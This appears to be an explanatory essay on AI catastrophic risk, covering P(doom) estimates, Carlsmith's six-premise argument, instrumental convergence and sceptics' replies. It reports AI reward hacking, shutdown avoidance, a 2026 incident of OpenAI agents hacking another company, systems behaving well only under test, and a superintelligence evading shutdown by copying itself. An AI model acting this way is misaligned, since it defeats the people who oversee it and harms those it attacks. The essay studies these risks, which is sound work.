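# How the strength of arguments for AI catastrophic risk affects what researchers and policymakers do

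## What does it mean for an argument about AI catastrophe to work?

The debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether advanced AI systems could cause harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society's basic functions, and what to do about it. The most common argument is that developers may build systems more capable than any human before they know how to control them. AI developers have debated this for decades, and in September 2026 the debate reached a much wider audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the leading companies were racing to build systems they could not control. More than 1,300 computer scientists had already called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with an essay asking for a global slowdown. Sanger and Volz reported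 in the New York Times article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Washington offered almost no substantive response.

An argument about AI catastrophe can work in three senses. It can be strong, meaning that its premises justify its conclusion. It can be persuasive, meaning that its audience comes to believe the conclusion. It can also lead someone to act. An argument can easily succeed in one sense and fail in another. For example, a legislature can pass a good law for a bad reason, and a person can accept every premise without doing anything differently.

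### Terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, illustrated this in a 2022 talk with a boat-racing video game. As Gates told it, the designers wanted the boat to win races but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in one corner of the course collecting bonus items. This is harmless in a game, but people fear misalignment in a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, because they might be unable to correct it once it was running.

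Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale given above. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A future in which machines permanently held all the power would be existential even if nobody died.

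Writers often blur catastrophic and existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, cites a 2023 article by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in which "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" appear to be synonyms. The paper proposes keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That would be tidier, but it would leave out permanent disempowerment, which many people who worry about AI have in mind.

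### Reading a P(doom) figure

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that each figure is a subjective judgement about factors such as how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to align and how well governments will cope. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts by Field, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Those two plainly disagree, but when figures are closer together it is harder to tell whether people disagree, because they may have answered different questions.

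The time span of a risk estimate is the easiest part to lose when others repeat it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade" (by about 2036). The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly in its text, but its opening summary changed the period to "this decade", which had only about four years left. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, 10% by 2036 would mean roughly 4% by the end of 2030.

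People also define "doom" differently. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, whereas Yampolskiy's is for existential catastrophe, and Field's survey gives no date for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the outcomes that people count as "doom". Someone could consistently give a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes.

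Forecasters who hold the same beliefs can also report different risks because their estimates assume different conditions. Suppose two forecasters both think disaster is 80% likely if nobody takes adequate precautions, that such precautions would remove the danger, and that there is a one-in-four chance nobody will take them. One reports 80%, the risk without precautions. The other multiplies the two numbers and reports 20%, the overall risk. Their published estimates would make one look like a pessimist and the other a moderate.

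Even identical estimates of the probability of catastrophe can hide differences. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability into four components, for which its authors knew of no expert estimates, and notes that scenarios with the same total probability can lead to very different economic growth and welfare. It also repeats a caveat that forecasters on forecasting platforms risk no penalty for predicting survival, because nobody would be left to score them if they were wrong.

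### Strong arguments and persuasive ones

The fact that an argument convinces people does not show that it should. Hahn (2020) makes this point in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* about persuasion researchers, who often choose their "strong" arguments by testing them on volunteers. This shows only that those volunteers found the arguments strong. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) recounts how the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that prompts mostly favourable thoughts in people who think about it. That definition makes "strong arguments persuade" almost true by definition. Argumentation theorists have tests of strength, drawn from logic and probability, that do not depend on the audience.

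Radon shows how a strong argument can fail to get people to act. This radioactive gas seeps out of the ground and builds up in houses, and the Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 US lung cancer deaths a year to it. Testing is easy and a dangerous house can be fixed. Yet Hevey (2017), in *Radon Risk and Remediation*, reports that fewer than 40% of residents in one high-radon area accepted a free test, and that in general only about one in five people who find dangerous levels do anything about them. Repeating the information helps, but slowly. *The efficacy of public health information for encouraging radon gas awareness* covers 2,390 people who were already interested in testing. One encounter with the information was enough for 20% of them, 65% needed two to five encounters over several months, and the rest took years. Engineers and physical scientists were among the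 most likely to delay, although one might expect people with technical training to respond to the numbers.

Radon also provides an example of a weak argument that succeeds. Hevey describes research in which people felt more threatened when they read that radon "invades" homes than when they read that it "seeps" into them. The word "invades" adds no evidence, so it doesn't strengthen the argument for taking precautions. It still made people more worried, though that doesn't mean they would be more likely to buy a test kit.

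A bare P(doom) figure may do something similar. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, argues that people tend to trust a number over a verbal estimate, even though a probability has no authority of its own. If so, "10%" given without the reasoning behind it persuades people more than it should. The number can still be an honest report of what someone believes.

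Strength and persuasiveness can still go together. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gathers O'Keefe's statistical reviews of persuasion experiments and finds that messages were slightly more persuasive when they stated their conclusion openly, named their sources, spelled out their reasoning or rebutted objections. The correlations ran from about 0.07 to 0.14; by one common conversion, 0.10 means that 55 people in a hundred are persuaded instead of 45. But these practices concern how an argument is presented, and a clear, well-sourced argument can still be wrong. In the experiments behind *The paradox of argument strength*, adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made the whole case less persuasive. If that carries over to AI, advocates who add a far-fetched scenario to a solid one make their case less persuasive.

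### Six steps from argument to action

Between an argument and any action lie at least six steps. Take an invented senator, Ruth Dalby, who sits on a committee that oversees technology. A researcher wants her to back a bill that would make AI companies submit their most capable models to outside safety tests before release. The attempt can fail at any of these points:

1. Hearing the argument. The researcher's email goes to an aide with several hundred others to read, and Dalby never sees it.
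2. Understanding it. She gets a briefing but leaves with the idea that the danger is a robot that hates people, which she sensibly dismisses.
3. Believing it. She follows the reasoning and rejects a premise: engineers, she thinks, would notice a misbehaving system and switch it off.
4. Caring about it. She puts the risk at 5% and files it with asteroid strikes. A hospital in her state is closing this year.
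5. Supporting a measure. She is now alarmed, but she doubts that outside tests would catch the problem, and nobody has offered her anything better.
6. Bearing a cost, or coordinating with others. She praises the bill in an interview. Then a company hints that it may build its next data centre in another state, and colleagues tell her that China will not stop. She would vote for the bill if the others did, and each of them is thinking the same.

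Public health researchers have worked with chains like this for decades. Hevey counts 17 steps between encountering a radon warning and confirming that the house is safe. The psychologist McGuire, whose model guided the campaign in *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, used three broad stages (attention, comprehension and acceptance) and expected to lose part of the audience at each. These losses compound. *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®* evaluated an Australian campaign that promoted the arts as good for mental health. Of the people surveyed, 24% knew the message; 49% of those understood it, 97% of those agreed with it and 72% of those intended to act. Only about 8% of everyone surveyed made it through all four steps, even though about half or more continued at each step after the first.

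Some of these losses are visible in AI too. In early 2022 Gates interviewed 86 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Only about 39% had heard of "AI alignment", while about 76% had heard of "AI safety". Those figures are old, and hearing is probably the step that has changed most since. Understanding remains a problem even for attentive listeners. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on a popular podcast. For 76% of them, the supporting argument relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. A listener in Dalby's position has to supply the missing premise and may supply the wrong one. On existential risk, the two camps mostly agreed about present facts but disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, so a briefing full of current facts may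 do little to make a listener believe the argument.

The best evidence on the later steps comes from research on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a passage of literature. The best intervention for each outcome raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a hundred-point scale, policy support by 2.6 points, and willingness to share information on social media by 12.1%. Participants could then complete up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and each completed page paid for a real tree to be planted. No intervention increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. Fatigue may be part of the explanation, because the interventions that reduced planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for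 the time people had already spent, five of the eleven interventions did increase planting. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that some apparent indifference comes from limits on how much effort people can make, and legislators have those limits too.

The steps can happen in a different order. Dalby might back the bill as a favour to a colleague and come to believe in the risk afterwards. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) tested such a chain on an Australian obesity campaign in *From awareness to behaviour* and found links that skipped stages. They also cite a critic who wants advertisers to drop the model altogether. The chain is still useful as a list of places to look for a failure, because the remedies differ. *Co-Designing Communication* describes a theory of precaution in which media warnings help people who have never heard of a hazard, testimony helps those who have heard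 of it but not engaged, and people who have decided to act mainly need to know how to do it and what it costs.

### Who can do what

AI researchers can choose what to work on, refuse a project, speak publicly or leave. In September 2026, some left or spoke publicly. The Indian Express article *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* reports Coxon's resignation and public warnings from two safety researchers who had left Google DeepMind and Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous AI capabilities.

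Company leaders control more. They decide how fast to train new models, when to release them, how much to spend on safety and what to lobby for. They are also the clearest case of people believing in the risk without acting on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* observed in 2025 that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all mentioned risks of about 10–25% while developing AI at full speed. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown and Altman was telling staff that OpenAI was open to one. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes slowing down more expensive.

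Legislators can hold hearings, write laws and fund the agencies that enforce them. Their staff largely decide which arguments reach them and in what form. After the September warnings, one Republican representative asked for a special session on AI, and two senators were already drafting a bill. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing to China. Members of the public can vote, protest, write to their representatives and refuse to buy a product, though they cannot stop a training run. They also tell politicians, through polls, how much support a position will lose them.

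### What the evidence can show

Surveys record what people believe at one moment, but they are weak evidence of why people believe it. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments while those who find them silly stop reading. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

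Experiments can show that a message changed people's beliefs, because participants are randomly assigned to the messages they see. This allowed Vlasceanu and colleagues to attribute a change in belief to their intervention. But such experiments are far removed from the decisions that matter. Most of their participants came from online panels, the effects were measured within minutes, and the most demanding task offered was checking a few pages of numbers. No experiment has randomly varied whether a chief executive believes in AI risk and then measured the effect on the company's actions.

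Campaign records, such as logs of briefings and of what lawmakers did next, cover real people over longer periods, but they are easy to misread. In the arts campaign, 42% of everyone surveyed intended to act on the message, including many who had never come across it, which means that much of that intention did not come from the campaign. Kite and colleagues found that recognising the obesity campaign was clearly linked to trying to eat less fast food or exercise more, yet a separate evaluation of the campaign's first phase found no effect on behaviour. People already inclined to change may simply have been more likely to notice the advertisements. Similarly, a lawmaker who agrees to a briefing on AI risk may already have been partly convinced.

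Political events have stakes that experiments lack, but they seldom isolate a cause. The warnings of September 2026 came shortly after a swarm of about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company. The senators who then called for new rules had both heard an argument and seen an incident, and the sequence of events doesn't show which one moved them.

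## What are the main arguments, and where are they contested?

Warnings like Coxon's are short versions of a longer argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split that argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave a probability for each. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and he warned readers that people who choose such work are likely to be worried about the risk already.

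### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would get them. They need not be superintelligent, since an APS system could be outstanding at hacking but poor at history. Other dangerous technology can do damage that is hard to clean up, such as nuclear contamination, but APS systems could also work against the people trying to stop them.

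Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
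| Power-seeking: some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. On alignment, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select for behaviour they can measure and do not directly control the objectives that produce it. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that.

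He saw a wide gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. After such a disaster, governments might ban some systems and companies might recall others. People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to some countries using less nuclear power, and scientists have not gone on to clone humans.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not say there which premises he had revised. But even if APS systems and strong incentives to build them were both certain, his other original probabilities would give a total of only 9.9%. So he must have become more worried about at least one of the later premises, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

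The result is sensitive to the inputs. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% doubles the overall probability to about 10%, and lowering it to 10% cuts the overall probability to 1.3%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives just under 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

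### Does a chain of premises mislead?

People who estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises disagree about whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, has criticised what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting a claim into steps makes it look too unlikely. This can happen because forecasters are often reluctant to give very high probabilities. If six premises are each 95% likely but a cautious forecaster puts each at 80%, multiplying them gives 26% instead of 74%.

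Forecasters may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The 65% for power-seeking applies to a world where APS systems exist, many people want them, and safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones. Anyone who still has the present world in mind will probably give too low a number. The chain of premises also leaves out some routes to the same outcome. A company might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two.

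The opposite worry is that a chain of premises can make a far-fetched conclusion seem credible. A reader who knows nothing about the six premises but finds each fairly plausible might give each one a probability of 60%. Multiplying these gives 4.7%, which is close to Carlsmith's answer but has no evidence behind it. Carlsmith had a related doubt, because his scenario struck him as one very specific way for things to go, and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

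Replacing the steps with a single overall estimate would not solve the problem. Such an estimate can hide how many separate things have to happen, as Carlsmith told a critic in a forum discussion of his report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. His appendix restates the argument with three premises, to which he assigns probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to just over 4.5%. The agreement between this version and his others offers limited reassurance, because he had adjusted his figures to make them consistent. A better check is to ask how much support each premise has when it is stated as strongly as the conclusion requires. The most thorough attempt to do this concerns power-seeking.

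### Instrumental convergence

The premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking both rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

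Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence establish too little. Even if power would help agents with many different goals, it doesn't follow that those agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

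Defenders answer that an AI system may have no such scruples, because training can give it the wrong goals. In Russell's hypothetical example, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. The real examples are milder. One agent had learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

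Thorstad replies that such failures come largely from simple systems. Language models learn from an enormous range of human writing and understand what people mean. He gave the cancer task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but weaker evidence about what a system will do, because a system that describes the right action in conversation may act differently when it works alone on a long task.

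Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a leading result in 2021, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends the conclusion that the vast majority of objectives favour plans that avoid shutdown. The 2021 model has an agent moving between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

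Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward from the best plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to do well later, averaged over the goals it might have.

The theorem applies when the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another. Among all the ways of shuffling the rewards between states, at least as many then give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other. For example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in any of three positions. If the four end states have different rewards and the robot cares only about the long run, it will go wherever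 the reward is highest, so it will switch itself off in only a quarter of the possible shuffles.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he denies that it supports a prediction of catastrophe. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The result also depends on how the model represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single off state with a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. With nine of these states and three positions in the room, the highest reward now falls in a harmless state in three-quarters of the shuffles. If the counting argument is sound, developers can easily make agents harmless this way. But if a clever agent would treat the nine states as one, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

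Thorstad's most damaging objection is that training does not pick goals by shuffling them at random. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If his options also included blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime. But that doesn't mean he is law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing did not choose his values at random.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defended instrumental convergence in response to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He considered agents that maximise expected utility, with randomly drawn goals, and concluded that the claim contains at least an element of truth but is often of little use for prediction, because nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. A large fortune is more useful for some goals, and a loyal army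 for others. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

Thorstad's objection and Tarsney's defence are compatible, and together they make the case for catastrophic risk depend mostly on how hard alignment is. If developers can reliably give AI agents goals that rule out taking over, it doesn't matter what randomly chosen goals would lead agents to do. If developers can't, even Tarsney's modest result is worrying, because the exception he identifies is the case people fear most. Tarsney says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

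### Other routes to catastrophe

Thorstad cites a 2024 review by the philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini for the view that power-seeking is one of the two central arguments for existential risk. The other is the singularity hypothesis, which holds that an AI system able to improve itself will do so repeatedly, with each improvement making the next one easier, until it is far more capable than humans. Carlsmith's argument does not require the singularity hypothesis, but a very rapid rise in capability would make disempowerment more likely because people would have less time to learn from smaller failures.

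AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, published a longer list of ten arguments in 2024, most with two or three counterarguments. One closely resembles Carlsmith's, and several others do not depend on AI systems seeking power.

The clearest example is misuse, since AI could help people make weapons that they could not otherwise make. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed a system for designing medicines, and it generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. Thorstad's paper does not weaken this argument, because the dangerous goals belong to humans. However, the argument supports catastrophic risk better than existential risk. AI Impacts points out that a weapon capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced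 AI, and that inventing a terrible weapon does not make its use highly likely. A related argument on the list is that AI might give one group enough power to impose a future that it likes and that most other people would consider catastrophic.

Competitive pressure can produce results that no competitor wants. If a safer system costs more or performs worse, a cautious company falls behind a reckless one. This argument mainly supports other arguments for catastrophic risk, since it explains why sensible people might release a system they suspect is dangerous. AI Impacts objects that nobody knows how AI will affect the world's many competitions. One reader of its list of arguments suggested that AI could ease some of them, for instance by checking satellite images for violations of arms treaties.

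A third group of arguments is about people gradually losing influence. People may hand over more and more decisions because AI systems decide better, or events may move too fast for anyone to make a considered choice. These scenarios don't involve a machine rebelling. AI Impacts replies that people already control software that far outperforms them at many tasks, and that AI systems might have to compete for users as companies do. The objection is strong as long as users can tell when a system serves them badly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for the mechanisms they assume. Gradual scenarios are also harder to test than ones with a rebellion, because each step can look like an ordinary business decision.

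Other arguments on the list are more like reasons for general caution. One is that AI would be like a second species, and humans dominate other animals through their superior abilities. Carlsmith called that comparison suggestive but far from airtight, noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Another is that developers do not understand how their systems work internally, which makes surprises more likely but not necessarily large. The weakest is that AI will have large effects and that large effects bring large risks, since electricity has also had enormous effects and is not considered an existential risk.

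The tenth argument appeals to expert concern. According to AI Impacts, the median member of several relevant groups often puts the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power between 0.4% and 5%. But none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Citing their concern also risks counting the same evidence twice. If the experts became worried because they read the other nine arguments, their worry adds only their judgement that those arguments are good.

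AI Impacts asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum, which of the ten arguments they found compelling. LessWrong has discussed the dangers of AI for many years, and one commenter described it as devoted to promoting the arguments in favour. Its regular readers had mostly met these arguments before and chose whether to vote, so the polls show what appeals to an unusually well-informed and worried audience. Another commenter was surprised that expert opinion came out as the least compelling argument, but this is understandable among people who feel able to judge the arguments directly. A member of Congress with little time to study them might well rank it first. One reader who was concerned about AI thought none of the ten explained that concern well.

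AI Impacts itself says the ten arguments often describe the same scenario in different terms or draw on the same evidence. Someone who finds all ten moderately convincing therefore does not have ten independent reasons to worry.

### The sceptics' arguments

Sceptics have made most of their case in interviews, blogs and newspapers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three of their arguments premise by premise and find each inadequate. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development.

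According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. On this view, such talk also attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and turns legislators towards imaginary future systems. Swoboda and colleagues question whether talk of extinction has these effects. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment. In 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk, the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also cite an analysis in which public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased.

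That evidence shows that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received otherwise, and the authors accept that some trade-offs are likely. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives a newer version of the complaint, in which stories about superintelligence hide the growing concentration of economic and computing power in a few hands. The two sides partly share this concern, since one of the routes on AI Impacts' list is a small group using AI to impose its preferred future. The distraction argument does not contradict any of Carlsmith's premises, because claims about extinction could be correct even if discussing them wastes legislators' time.

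Sceptics who make the argument from human frailty accept that AI might be dangerous but trace the danger to careless, greedy or malicious people. They say there are already good reasons to restrain such people, so there is little need to study machine takeovers as well. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument fails on either meaning of "frailty". If it means recognisable faults such as recklessness, some disasters may not involve it, because researchers working separately could each act reasonably and jointly create something dangerous. If it covers every decision that turns out badly, the argument is trivially true and gives no guidance on what to fix. Finding out which faults matter most may also require studying the takeover scenarios. The sceptics are still right that better regulation of ordinary carelessness would reduce several risks at once.

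According to the checkpoints argument, people will have many chances to stop an AI catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI system tried to wipe them out, and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. Others note that an AI system would depend on humans for electricity, chips and repairs until machines ran the whole economy.

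Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could copy itself to other computers, make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. This reply assumes much of what is in dispute, since being better than humans at every mental task would not by itself give a system factories, money or an army. Carlsmith, who took the risk seriously, pointed out that large projects need equipment that people would notice, and that a hacker's success depends on the defences in place at the time.

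Their reply about the earlier checkpoints is better. Pinker's advice is sound, but it depends on everyone following it. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it, and then agree not to finish it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading AI company joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

Another common objection is that the whole argument is unfalsifiable. Koçak and colleagues describe the reasoning of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who holds that a claim with no testable hypothesis is closer to religion than to science. Andreessen also sees a contradiction in the idea that a machine clever enough to destroy the world would blindly follow a faulty instruction.

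An intelligent system can have a bad goal, because skill at achieving a goal is different from having a good one. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not make it try to win. Carlsmith's claims can also be tested. He chose 2070 partly because many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, and evidence on the early premises could come much sooner.

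Andreessen has a better point about the alignment premise. Believers count bad behaviour in a test as evidence of danger, but when a system behaves well, they can say that it is hiding its real goals. If they reason this way, no test result could count against the premise. Carlsmith avoided this problem by treating deception as a specific behaviour that only some systems would have reason to adopt. Other believers could avoid it by saying in advance which test results would reassure them. Some have noticed the problem, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a section on making existential risk empirically testable.

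In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a broader alternative, arguing that AI is a "normal technology". They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly, and familiar safeguards such as audits and computer security to keep pace. If they are right, this most weakens the disempowerment premise, since gradual change gives people time to correct mistakes. Swoboda and colleagues replied to the human frailty argument that people can learn from a disaster with most technologies but would probably get only one attempt with a hostile superintelligence, and that reply applies here too. So the disagreement is largely about whether people will be able to survive serious failures and learn from them. Slow adoption also protects people less from agents that a developer runs on its own computers, as OpenAI was doing in the summer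 of 2026 when its agents hacked another company.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 has changed

The recent evidence bears mostly on the early premises. The probability that it will be possible to build the kind of AI Carlsmith describes by 2070 should now be much higher than the 65% he gave in 2021. The agents in the 2026 attack showed skill at hacking, one of the tasks on his list. Their success does not prove that they outperform the best human hackers, as his definition requires, but developers still have more than forty years to build agents that do.

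The premise that companies will have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan also looks stronger. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised tools might do the work without such systems, but AI companies have since built planning agents anyway. In the usual method, which Tarsney described in 2025, software carries out a language model's plans and reports the results back to it, turning a model that is not much of an agent by itself into one. Agents that can replace human labour could be worth enormous sums, which gives companies a strong reason to continue. Yet even certainty about both premises would raise the product of Carlsmith's original probabilities only to 9.9%.

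Evidence about how difficult alignment is remains mixed. Language models understand human intentions far better than many of the early thought experiments assumed, and one reader of AI Impacts' list thought this made the main argument much less compelling. The 2026 attack suggests that alignment is hard, because the agents understood what people wanted and still did something else. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the condition that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell training from real use, which would make the difficulty of alignment harder to test. Such a system could behave well only while being tested, so passing a test would be weaker evidence that it was aligned.

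No incident has caused anywhere near the trillion dollars of damage in the power-seeking premise. This is weaker evidence for safety than it sounds, because Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first. One of his main reasons for doubting the premise was that people might respond well to those failures. How much the 2026 attack should change estimates therefore depends on how developers and governments respond. The premise becomes less likely if they fix the underlying problem and more likely if they patch only one fault.

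The evidence has little bearing on disempowerment. No AI system has tried to take power from humanity as a whole and met organised resistance, and a break-in at one company is weak evidence of how such an attempt would go. Nor does it answer Thorstad's main challenge, since an agent that will hack a company may still be far from one that would accept the ruin of humanity to reach its goal. Whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe is mostly a question of values, so no incident could settle it.

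## How does argumentation theory judge such arguments?

Argumentation theory studies how people support claims with reasons and when those reasons are good enough. Much of it deals with arguments whose premises make a conclusion more likely without proving it. Nearly every argument about AI catastrophe is of this kind, so finding an argument's weak point and estimating how far the argument should change someone's mind is more useful than pointing out that nobody has proved that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

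### The parts of an argument

In 1958 the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed dividing an argument into six parts. The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, and the grounds are the facts that support it. The warrant is a general rule connecting those facts to the claim, and the backing is the reason to trust the rule. The qualifier, such as "probably", shows how firmly the speaker holds the claim, and the rebuttal is a condition under which the claim would fail.

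Campaigners often say that AI should meet the safety standards of aviation or medicines. In Toulmin's terms, the argument might look like this:

| Part | In the argument about AI |
|---|---|
| Claim | Developers should have to show that their most capable systems are safe before releasing them |
| Grounds | Several of these developers say that such systems could kill very large numbers of people |
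| Warrant | Anyone who sells a product that could kill many people should first show that it is safe |
| Backing | Rules like this have made flying and medicines much safer |
| Qualifier | Presumably, and only for the most capable systems |
| Rebuttal | Unless nobody knows how to test for the danger, or delay would do more harm than release |

Critics tend to attack the grounds by saying that the companies exaggerate, but the backing deserves at least as much attention. In 1938 Congress made a good rule requiring drug makers to show that new products were safe before selling them, but a liquid medicine had already killed more than 100 Americans the year before. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes.

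Yann LeCun uses the same comparison to argue against alarm. In one of the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he pointed out that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements, and he expected the same of AI. Roman Yampolskiy argued on the same podcast that a single failure of a superintelligence could be irreversible. If Yampolskiy is right, LeCun's comparison and part of the case for aviation-style rules both fail, because nobody could learn from the failure. Campaigners could compare AI to medicines instead, since clinical trials expose a few volunteers to a drug before the public gets it, but this comparison only works if an AI system that is harmless in a trial stays harmless outside it.

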